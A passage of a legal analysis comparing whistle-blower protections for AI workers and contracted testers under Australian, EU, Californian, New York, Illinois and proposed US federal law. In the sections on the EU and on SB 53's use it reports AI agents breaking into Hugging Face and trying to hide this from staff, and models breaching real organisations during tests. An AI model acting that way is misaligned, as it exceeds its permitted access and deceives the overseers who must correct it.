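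The waiting period is a drawback for AI because a company can release a model and replace it within 90 days. ASIC also has no particular knowledge of AI safety. The tester could try the emergency route, but might struggle to show imminent danger from a model that could help an attacker at some unknown time. British law has no waiting period, and a worker can tell an MP first. But the Australian conditions are mostly facts that a worker can check in advance, whereas a British worker who goes to the press must guess whether a tribunal will later find the disclosure reasonable.

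Australia's remedies are also broader. Nobody can enforce a contract against a whistle-blower for making a protected disclosure, so the AI company could not rely on its non-disclosure agreement with the tester. Retaliation is a crime, and the ban is not limited to the employer. In a civil claim, the tester need only point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of retaliation, and the company must then disprove the claim. Courts can award compensation or order an employer to take a worker back.

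The tester might avoid the wait if a federal committee already had an inquiry open. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, privilege covers documents that people submit to a committee and the preparation of those documents. The Act also makes it an offence to punish someone for evidence they have given or propose to give, whereas the British Act of 1892 does not protect witnesses who have not yet spoken. But these protections help only if a committee has chosen to look at the subject, and a committee that has not heard about the test result may have no reason to.

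## The European Union: the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

British and Australian law both list members of parliament among the people to whom a worker may report wrongdoing. European Union (EU) law does not, although it protects a wider range of people than British law. That protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, which requires each member state to pass its own law meeting certain minimum standards. A worker in Berlin, for example, relies on a German statute. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

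### Whom the Directive protects, and for which reports

The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, whatever their contract. Besides employees and civil servants, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. A non-executive director, as Helen Toner was at OpenAI, would qualify, whereas the British Act does not cover such directors.

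The European Union explains in the Directive's preamble that whistle-blowers need protection because they depend economically on the organisation they report. For the same reason, the Directive protects colleagues and relatives whom the organisation might punish in the whistle-blower's place, and companies that the whistle-blower owns or works for.

The range of subjects is narrower. A report must concern a breach of EU law in a fixed list of fields: public procurement, financial services, product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food and animal welfare, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. Reports may also concern harm to the EU's finances, breaches of its competition and state aid rules, or some corporate tax schemes. Member states may choose to protect reports on other subjects.

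A breach can be an illegal act or one that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. A worker can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, as well as an attempt to hide one. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She is still protected if she makes an honest mistake, and her motives are irrelevant.

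### Reporting inside the company, to an authority and to the public

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must confirm receipt of a report within seven days and tell the worker within a further three months what they have done or plan to do about it. They must open the channel to their own workers and may open it to contractors.

A worker may skip this step and go straight to an authority that her member state has chosen for the purpose. The authority has the same deadlines, except that it can take six months where the case justifies it. A report to the relevant EU body counts in the same way. A worker who goes public has protection only if one of these conditions applies:

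1. She has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

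A worker who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret, provided she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She may even copy documents that her contract forbids her to take, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook, unless obtaining them was itself a crime, such as hacking. No agreement can remove these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Meta therefore could not have used a severance agreement like Sarah Wynn-Williams's to block a disclosure that met the Directive's conditions. A memoir, however, would have had to meet the stricter conditions for public disclosure.

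### The employer's burden of proof

The Directive's rules on proof especially favour workers. Suppose again that a company blames budget cuts for dismissing an engineer who reported a danger. In the EU, she need only show that she made the report and suffered harm, unlike under the American rule that Ganz and Koch favour. The court must then presume retaliation, and the company must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

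The preamble sets a stricter test, requiring the company to show that its decision "was not linked in any way" to the report. If the budget cuts were real but managers chose this engineer because she had complained, the company should lose. The directive limits a weak employee's ability to make herself harder to dismiss by filing a report. She would need reasonable grounds for it, the company could still rely on a documented record of poor work, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

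The rule covers many kinds of harm besides dismissal, including a bad reference, a cancelled contract for services and blacklisting across an industry. Member states must provide full compensation and penalise those who retaliate, but they decide the details, so the Directive does not guarantee a dismissed engineer her old job.

### Article 87 and the date of 2 August 2026

The AI Act became law in 2024. Article 87, a single sentence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the people who report them. Like most of the Act, it took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks). During that year, workers who reported breaches of these duties had no clear protection.

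Some workers may have had partial cover during that year. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) notes that the Directive already applied to product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security, and some AI problems fall under those headings. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, made the same argument about product safety, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. A worker who relied on this argument would have risked a court rejecting it.

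In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed some of its rules, but it did not change when whistle-blower protection starts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change in the text, shows no changes to Article 87 or the general start date. The amendment delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake this delay for a general pause.

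The delay still affects whistle-blowers because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply. An engineer who finds that a recruitment system does not meet the future standards for high-risk AI can report it under the AI Act only once those standards take effect, though she may already be able to rely on privacy law.

When the EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022, it added that law to the list in the Directive's annex. For the AI Act, it relied on Article 87 alone and did not amend the list. A national statute that protects only reports about the listed laws may therefore not cover the AI Act until the national parliament updates it. The information site artificialintelligenceact.eu warns of such a lag. A worker could argue that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies in every member state without a national law. This argument is strong, but being the first to make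 it in court would be a risk for her.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool for insiders in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a company the office supervises can send reports and documents anonymously in any official EU language. They can then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

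The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It runs two other channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares with the tool:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
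|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act, including by makers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems, but not the special duties of model makers | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | Breaches of the model maker's duties | No |

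The Commission's description of the whistle-blower tool does not include the number of reports received. Under the Directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly statistics, where available, on reports to national authorities, but this rule does not cover the AI Office.

If a company identifies an anonymous whistle-blower and punishes her, she has the same rights as someone who gave her name. To use the presumption of retaliation, she must prove to the court that she made the report, which means revealing her identity. A copy of her correspondence in the secure inbox could help her prove this. An anonymous reporting tool does not stop a company from searching its own systems for whoever had access to the information, as OpenAI reportedly does after leaks to the press.

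Most of the leading companies have their headquarters outside Europe, and people there can also use the tool. An engineer in San Francisco can inform the AI Office, but EU law would probably not protect her if her employer dismissed her. According to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable rights under the Directive. Koch compares the EU's position with that of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but can do little to protect the people who send them.

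Insiders can tell the AI Office what information to request from companies. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, including tests by outside evaluators. A company that answers such a request falsely can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also examine a model and ask the company to withdraw it. But it treats insiders' reports as confidential, so members of the European Parliament would not normally learn of them.

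### When a dangerous release is a breach

The Directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover a report of a danger that breaks no rule. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring safety measures that American federal law leaves largely to companies' own judgement. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm, for example through help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. As a rule, a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The maker of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, test the model, secure it, and track and report serious incidents.

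OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. According to METR, a company that signs must send the AI Office a report before it releases such a model in the EU, justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe any outside testing. If the company leaves a bad test result out of that report, an insider who knows the result can report a likely breach. In the United States, an insider who knew about such an omission would have had to look for a false statement to investors or customers.

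The Code also addresses the shorter safety tests that insiders at OpenAI described to the Financial Times in 2025. It recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release, whereas some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week. A shorter test is not automatically a breach, because the 20 days are a recommendation and the Code is only one way to comply with the law. Meta has not signed the Code and must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, so its staff may find it harder to tell whether a particular practice is a breach.

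Several kinds of danger remain outside these rules:

- **Judgements about acceptable risk.** Companies that follow the Code set out for themselves how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A researcher who thinks a well-documented risk is too high may simply disagree with a lawful decision. Jacob Coxon's warning that the whole industry is reckless would not be a report of a breach either.
- **Research before release.** The AI Act does not cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An insider who learns that the company is about to release the model without the required safeguards could still report a "very likely" breach.
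- **Older models.** Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released in the EU before August 2025 into line.

The research exemption matters for the incidents of summer 2026. Help Net Security presents two of them as what the EU wants to prevent. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and three Anthropic models breached real organisations during security tests, as the company disclosed on 30 July. Whether either company broke the AI Act may depend on whether the model was already on the European market and whether a test that reached real computers took place in "real-world conditions". A worker who reported such an incident would not have to resolve these questions, only have reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the Act.

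The rule against defeating the purpose of a law may help workers in borderline cases. If a company ran every required test but designed the tests so that they could not find a danger, a worker could argue that it had defeated the purpose of the AI Act without breaking its wording. It is not yet clear how far courts would accept this argument.

### Telling a member of parliament

Under the Directive, an external report goes to a "competent authority", a national body that the member state has designated to receive reports. The preamble's examples include regulators, courts, police, anti-corruption bodies and ombudsmen, but not parliaments. It lists telling "elected officials" as a way to make information public, along with using the media, trade unions or social media platforms. A worker who tells a member of parliament is therefore normally making a public disclosure, and must meet one of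 the three conditions for going public. Member states can set more generous rules.

This classification fits a private conversation badly. The Directive defines public disclosure as making information "available in the public domain", which a confidential letter to a legislator does not do. Under a literal reading, such a letter could be neither an external report nor a public disclosure, and a worker might have no protection for choosing a more cautious option than going public. The preamble suggests that the EU did not intend this result, but courts use a preamble only as a guide to what the articles mean.

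A cautious worker would not assume that a report to the European Parliament or one of its members counts as an external report under the Directive. The Directive treats reports to the "relevant institutions" of the EU like external reports, and the Parliament is an EU institution, but "relevant" probably refers to bodies that can act on a breach, such as the Commission or the EU's anti-fraud office. A parliamentary committee can hold a hearing on a dangerous model but cannot fine its maker, and a single member is not an institution.

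The safest course is to report to the AI Office first and approach a legislator only if it does not act within the three or six months. This resembles Australia's 90-day rule but is less certain, because the worker must also judge whether the authority's response was "appropriate". If the AI Office investigates and concludes that a breach was clearly minor, closing the case could be an appropriate response, and she might then have no protection if she went to parliament.

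### Uneven national laws

When Haugen testified to the European Parliament in November 2021, member states had less than six weeks left to put the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. All 27 now have such a law, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission took several countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined some of them for the delay. According to JD Supra's summary, a Commission report in July 2024 found faults in most of the areas that matter to an AI worker, including the subjects covered, the conditions for protection and the exemption from liability. By April 2026 the Commission had not taken enforcement action over the content of any national law.

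The Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* found that some countries protect workers only if they first report inside the organisation, although the Directive lets them go straight to the authorities. It also found gaps in the rules on burden of proof, interim relief, legal aid and compensation. In a country that requires internal reporting first, an engineer could go straight to the authorities, as the Directive allows, and still lose her case in the national courts. She might then sue the state for failing to implement the Directive, but that would take years and would not get her job back.

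The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, unions and other groups, consulted people in five countries, many of whom thought the directive's scope too narrow. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* stresses that limiting protection to certain fields of EU law can create uncertainty and discourage reports. This criticism applies strongly to AI, where a worker may need a lawyer to find out whether a danger is also a breach of the law.

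The Directive required the Commission to publish an assessment of the national laws by 17 December 2025, but the Commission was still collecting evidence in April 2026, when its public questionnaire closed. Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, welcomed the review but saw a risk that reopening the Directive could weaken it. For AI staff, the most useful changes would be to add the AI Act to the Directive's annex and to protect confidential reports to legislators.

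### The contracted tester in the EU

The Directive covers the tester, whether self-employed or employed by a testing firm. If the AI company cancelled the firm's contract or told competitors not to hire the tester, either act could count as retaliation, even though the company had never employed the tester. The British Act usually would not protect the tester in that situation.

The tester's difficulty is that the company broke no law. In the EU this will be less common for the most capable models, because a company that releases one despite a dangerous result must be able to show that it dealt with the risk. A tester who saw no sign of this could reasonably believe that the company had breached the AI Act, and would keep the protection even if the AI Office later disagreed. But a tester who knew that the company had given the result to the AI Office, added safeguards and met its legal duties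 would have no breach to report, and so no protection under the Directive, however dangerous the model still seemed.

The tester would also have to report to the AI Office first, through the anonymous tool if the tester preferred. The tester could safely go straight to the committee only by arguing, for instance, that the damage might be irreversible. This argument would be strongest if the company had published the model for anyone to download, because it could not recall the copies.

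If the AI company sued over its non-disclosure agreement in an EU court, the tester could ask the court to dismiss the case. A Californian court would not have to apply the Directive, so a tester who had signed a contract under Californian law would also need protection in California.

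## California: section 1102.5 of the Labor Code and SB 53

California's law matters most to AI staff because most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, also protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if their company has broken no law.

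### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids an employer to punish an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of a statute or regulation. The protection applies even if making such reports is part of her job, so a company cannot argue that a safety researcher is unprotected because she was only doing her ordinary work.

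Section 1102.5 protects employees even before they report anything. A company may not dismiss an engineer because it believes she may go to the authorities, or because she refused to take part in something illegal. It also may not punish her husband for her report if he works there. A new employer may not punish her for a report she made about a previous one, which is useful in an industry where staff move between a few competing companies.

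Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide for employees, explains how a retaliation case works. California already uses the two-step rule of proof that Ganz and Koch favour, which puts the heavier burden on the company. Since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation if the company acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, though the company can rebut this. The employee has three years to sue and need not complain to an agency first. She can win back her job and lost pay, compensation for distress and, if the employer acted with malice, punitive damages. She can also receive a separate penalty of up to $10,000, which is too small to deter an AI company, but the damages might deter one because AI engineers earn so much.

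### Whether a legislative committee counts

The section also protects an employee who informs or testifies before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". It does not define "public body", but a legislative committee fits the ordinary meaning, and nothing limits the term to Californian bodies. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who told the US Senate or the New York City Council about a breach of the law would therefore have a good claim if the company dismissed her for it.

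She would have a weaker claim if she had talked only to a senator's staff before the committee opened an inquiry, because a court would then have to treat the senator's office as a government agency. The section also does not stop an employer from acting against staff who reveal trade secrets. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires her to disclose them in confidence, so she would be safer giving technical details to committee staff in private than at a public hearing.

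A lesser-known statute protects witnesses even if they describe nothing illegal. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9414* makes it a misdemeanour to coerce someone into not appearing before a committee, or to take away a person's job because she "is, was, or may become a witness". But the definition in Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) covers only committees of California's own Senate and Assembly. Because the section creates a crime, a prosecutor has to bring the case. The employer can still dismiss a witness for an unrelated cause.

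California also limits the use of contracts to silence witnesses. Civil Code section 1670.11, as published by Public.Law, voids any term that waives a person's right to testify in a legislative proceeding about the other side's alleged crimes or sexual harassment. It applies only when the witness has received a subpoena, a court order or a written request from the Legislature or an administrative agency. It covers contracts made since the start of 2019, too late for Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Facebook dismissed in 2017. It would not help a witness who wanted to describe a dangerous but lawful release. Another California law expressly protects disclosures to a legislative committee, but according to FindLaw's text it covers only "improper governmental activities".

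### What SB 53 changed

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the usual European threshold. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which also have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework and, when they release a model, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

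These duties help whistle-blowers because a company that ignores one breaks the law, and any employee can report the breach under section 1102.5. The duties do not clearly cover Bullock and Arnold's 2025 hypothetical, in which a company misrepresents a test showing that its model can help people carry out cyberattacks. The ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines to include cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A large developer that lied about following its safety framework would still be in breach. Poor security, which William Saunders described to the Senate in 2024, can also be a breach, because a large developer's framework must now describe how it protects unreleased models from theft. A current engineer who found that her company was not doing what its framework described could tell a committee holding a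 hearing and rely on section 1102.5.

The Act's own whistle-blower chapter goes further, but for fewer people. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, it protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death, injury or damage to property
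- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it

Covered employees may report a breach of the Act. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer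 or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information already publicly available elsewhere.

She may take the report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. She can also call the attorney general's hotline, and according to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the office refers callers' reports to the responsible authority. The Act does not list the state legislature among the recipients. "Federal authority" might include a committee of Congress, but Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* both find it unclear whether the term includes an individual member.

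The legislature may still receive a covered employee's report indirectly, because the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can pass it on after considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature anonymised, combined information about such reports every year. The whistle-blower does not control what lawmakers learn through either route. The public cannot obtain her report under the state's public records law.

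Other clauses regulate how the company treats its staff:

1. **Contracts.** No rule, policy or contract may prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, including one under section 1102.5. OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully block such a report today.
2. **Notice.** The company must tell covered employees their rights, either by posting a notice at work and sending equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by written notice every year.
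3. **Internal channel.** A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must update them every month on its investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for an officer or director whom the report accuses.
4. **Court action.** The two-step rule of proof from section 1102.5 cases applies. A judge can order early relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the rules, and must consider whether refusing it would frighten other staff. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may have to pay a successful employee's lawyers.

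### The narrow scope and the case for it

According to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted the protection to covered employees. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed the removal of contractors among the final changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty for breaches from $10 million to $1 million. The expert report that the governor commissioned had recommended wider coverage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

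Many staff cannot tell whether they are covered employees under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. It also points out that a danger likely to kill 49 people falls below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and that the Act does not cover a huge cyberattack if a person directs the model. A risk that could kill hundreds, but in separate incidents, may not qualify either. In New York, the risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

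The Public Press went too far, though, when its comparison with other laws showed SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee can report a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, and she needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof that her prediction is right. The Act's list of incidents that have already caused harm helps to define which employees it covers, not what they can report. The newspaper also misread a clause on share prices as limiting what a whistle-blower can recover in court. The clause only excludes a fall in the value of equity from the damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

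Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover money under SB 53. Luskin complains that the Act does not mention back pay or compensation. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), it allows only court orders and legal fees, whereas Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that covered employees can claim damages. The dispute matters little to an employee who reports a breach of SB 53, since she can also sue under section 1102.5. It mainly affects someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, whom the new chapter was supposed to protect. She could also argue that her dismissal violated public policy, a claim that Californian judges developed without a statute, but she might not win.

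The internal channel has a similar weakness. An employee may use it in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. The Act does not forbid a company from finding out who sent an anonymous report, and this may be easy if only a few people can use the channel.

Supporters of SB 53 argue that a broader law would have failed. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, protected contractors, advisers and board members, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 under heavy pressure from industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI sees another advantage in limiting protection to people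 responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, since they can probably judge a danger best.

The political argument is persuasive, since the broader bill failed. The argument about trade secrets is much weaker, because SB 53 protects reports only to the authorities and to people inside the company. A contractor who could report to the attorney general in confidence would not expose secrets to competitors. The court procedure is a better reason to think the Act can work, since a dismissed safety researcher may get a court order while her case is pending and keep it during an appeal.

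### Use since January 2026

No lawsuit under the whistle-blower chapter appears to be public as of early December 2026. The attorney general's first annual report is not due until 2027, so nobody outside his office knows how many covered employees have used the law.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had violated the Act when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the Act basically asks companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty appears to have followed. An outsider can compare a company's published plan with its published results, but only staff or testers are likely to know about results the company left out.

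The state's ability to handle a technical report is also uncertain. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey, without giving the number of respondents, in which nobody from a frontier company was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert when they wrote, and Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

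Two events at OpenAI in 2026 show where the law is unclear. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in from staff, which may count as a critical safety incident involving deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it could argue that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, but an employee could answer that it was designed to test hacking, not deception. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed researchers for sharing information about rogue agents. Any who were covered employees and told the attorney general would have a strong claim, but SB 53 would not protect them for telling a journalist.

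Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He predicted that outside audits, which were in SB 1047, could return under California's next governor. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

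### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They closely resemble the Californian law, and all three could lose force if Congress overrides state AI rules. The table draws on METR's comparison of the three laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
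| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Special whistle-blower protection | Covered employees | None; existing state law applies | Covered employees, plus a wider rule on breaches |

All three states require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

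The RAISE Act has no special protection for whistle-blowers, but this does New York's workers little harm because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already covers individual contractors and dangers that break no law. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* warns companies to expect more complaints from current and former staff and contractors. James can already act on some of these complaints under the state's data security law, before the RAISE Act takes effect.

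Illinois copied California's class of covered employees but also bars retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any breach of SB 315. METR notes that this clause names no recipient, so it may protect disclosure to the press or the public. On that reading, it would also protect an employee who told a state legislator about a breach, even in private. The clause will probably cover few frontier AI staff, because the leading companies are based in other states.

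The Illinois audits will give legislators information that does not depend on an insider coming forward. Each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor the necessary materials, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company that carefully followed a weak framework could pass.

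The company must also keep the full audit report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so a committee will know that the document exists and can demand it. Under California's smaller version of this rule, a developer that redacts a safety document must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are less useful to legislators because California's Office of Emergency Services only has to send the legislature a yearly summary without company names or details, although it may pass on individual reports.

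### The contracted tester in California

Section 1102.5 protects employees, so it does not cover a self-employed tester unless a court decides that the company should have treated the tester as an employee. A tester employed by a testing firm is protected against retaliation by that firm. The section also applies to a "client employer", broadly a business that obtains workers from a labour contractor for its usual work, so it might apply to the AI company if the testing firm supplied the tester in this way.

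Section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who believes that the release was entirely lawful. SB 53 makes that belief less likely, because it requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a model. If the tester saw a result that concerned a catastrophic risk and the summary leaves it out, they may have reasonable cause to suspect a breach. A tester who counts as an employee could then tell a committee holding a hearing. If the company reported the result honestly and followed its framework, section 1102.5 does not apply.

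SB 53 protects people who report dangers that break no law, but the September 2025 amendments excluded outside evaluators from this protection. Ganz and Koch point out that a non-disclosure agreement can stop such an evaluator from going to the company's board, a regulator or the public, even when mass harm is imminent.

The tester's best protection as a witness is therefore section 9414 of the Government Code. The AI company would be committing a crime if it asked the testing firm to dismiss the tester for agreeing to appear before a committee of the California legislature, even though the release itself was lawful. The section does not cancel the non-disclosure agreement, and it may not cover a self-employed tester who loses a contract instead of a job. A committee chair can reduce the remaining risk by issuing a subpoena with the Rules Committee's permission, but the tester would still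 need a safe way to tell the chair that they had relevant information.

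## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No California statute clearly protects an engineer who warns a member of Congress about a dangerous but lawful AI release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would do so, because it covers dangers that break no law and includes members and committees of Congress among the people a worker may tell. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

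### What federal law covers now

The United States has no single whistle-blower law for private-sector workers. Congress has passed separate statutes for airlines, railways, nuclear power, finance and other industries, often after a disaster or a scandal. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken the law, but, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, it covers only government employees.

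The two main financial statutes do not protect all workers who report misconduct to Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covers listed companies, and since Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) the Dodd-Frank Act has protected only people who have reported to the SEC. If a private AI company dismissed an engineer for telling a senator that it had deceived its investors, neither statute would normally help her unless she had also written to the SEC before her dismissal.

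Anthropic's planned stock market listing would protect its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only when they report fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The Act would not protect staff who reported a dangerous model that the company had honestly described to investors.

Another federal statute protects employees of government contractors who tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several AI companies sell to the government, but a court might require the danger to be connected to the government contract, and a chatbot released to the public may have no such connection. Senator Grassley's office (2026) reports that the Senate passed a bill this year to strengthen protection for contractors' whistle-blowers, so legislation on whistle-blower protection can pass there.

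### Who and what the bill covers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 1792 and in the House as H.R. 3460, would prohibit employers from punishing current or former employees and independent contractors for certain reports about AI. It covers anyone in business who pays such workers, so it applies far beyond the companies that build AI. It could protect a nurse who reports a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank clerk who reports software that decides on loans. SB 53, by contrast, applies only to frontier AI companies.

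The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Many word processors now contain a chatbot, so a company could argue that the exclusion covers its chatbot. The argument would probably fail, because the bill's definition of AI also includes machine learning techniques, and the exclusion does not apply to those.

The bill protects reports of two things:

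- **An AI security vulnerability** is a lapse in security that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or an employer's failure "to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to people's health or safety or to the security of the country.

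William Saunders's Senate testimony about weak security at OpenAI would fall under the first definition, and he would not have needed to name a law that the weak security violated.

The second definition would protect an employee who foresaw that a model might break out of a test and attack another company. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of victims. It also covers national security, which Britain's list of failures omits.

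The bill requires a whistle-blower to reasonably believe that the conduct amounts to a vulnerability or a violation, but she could be wrong about the danger and still be protected. This standard is stricter than the one Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, which says a whistle-blower would only need to act in good faith.

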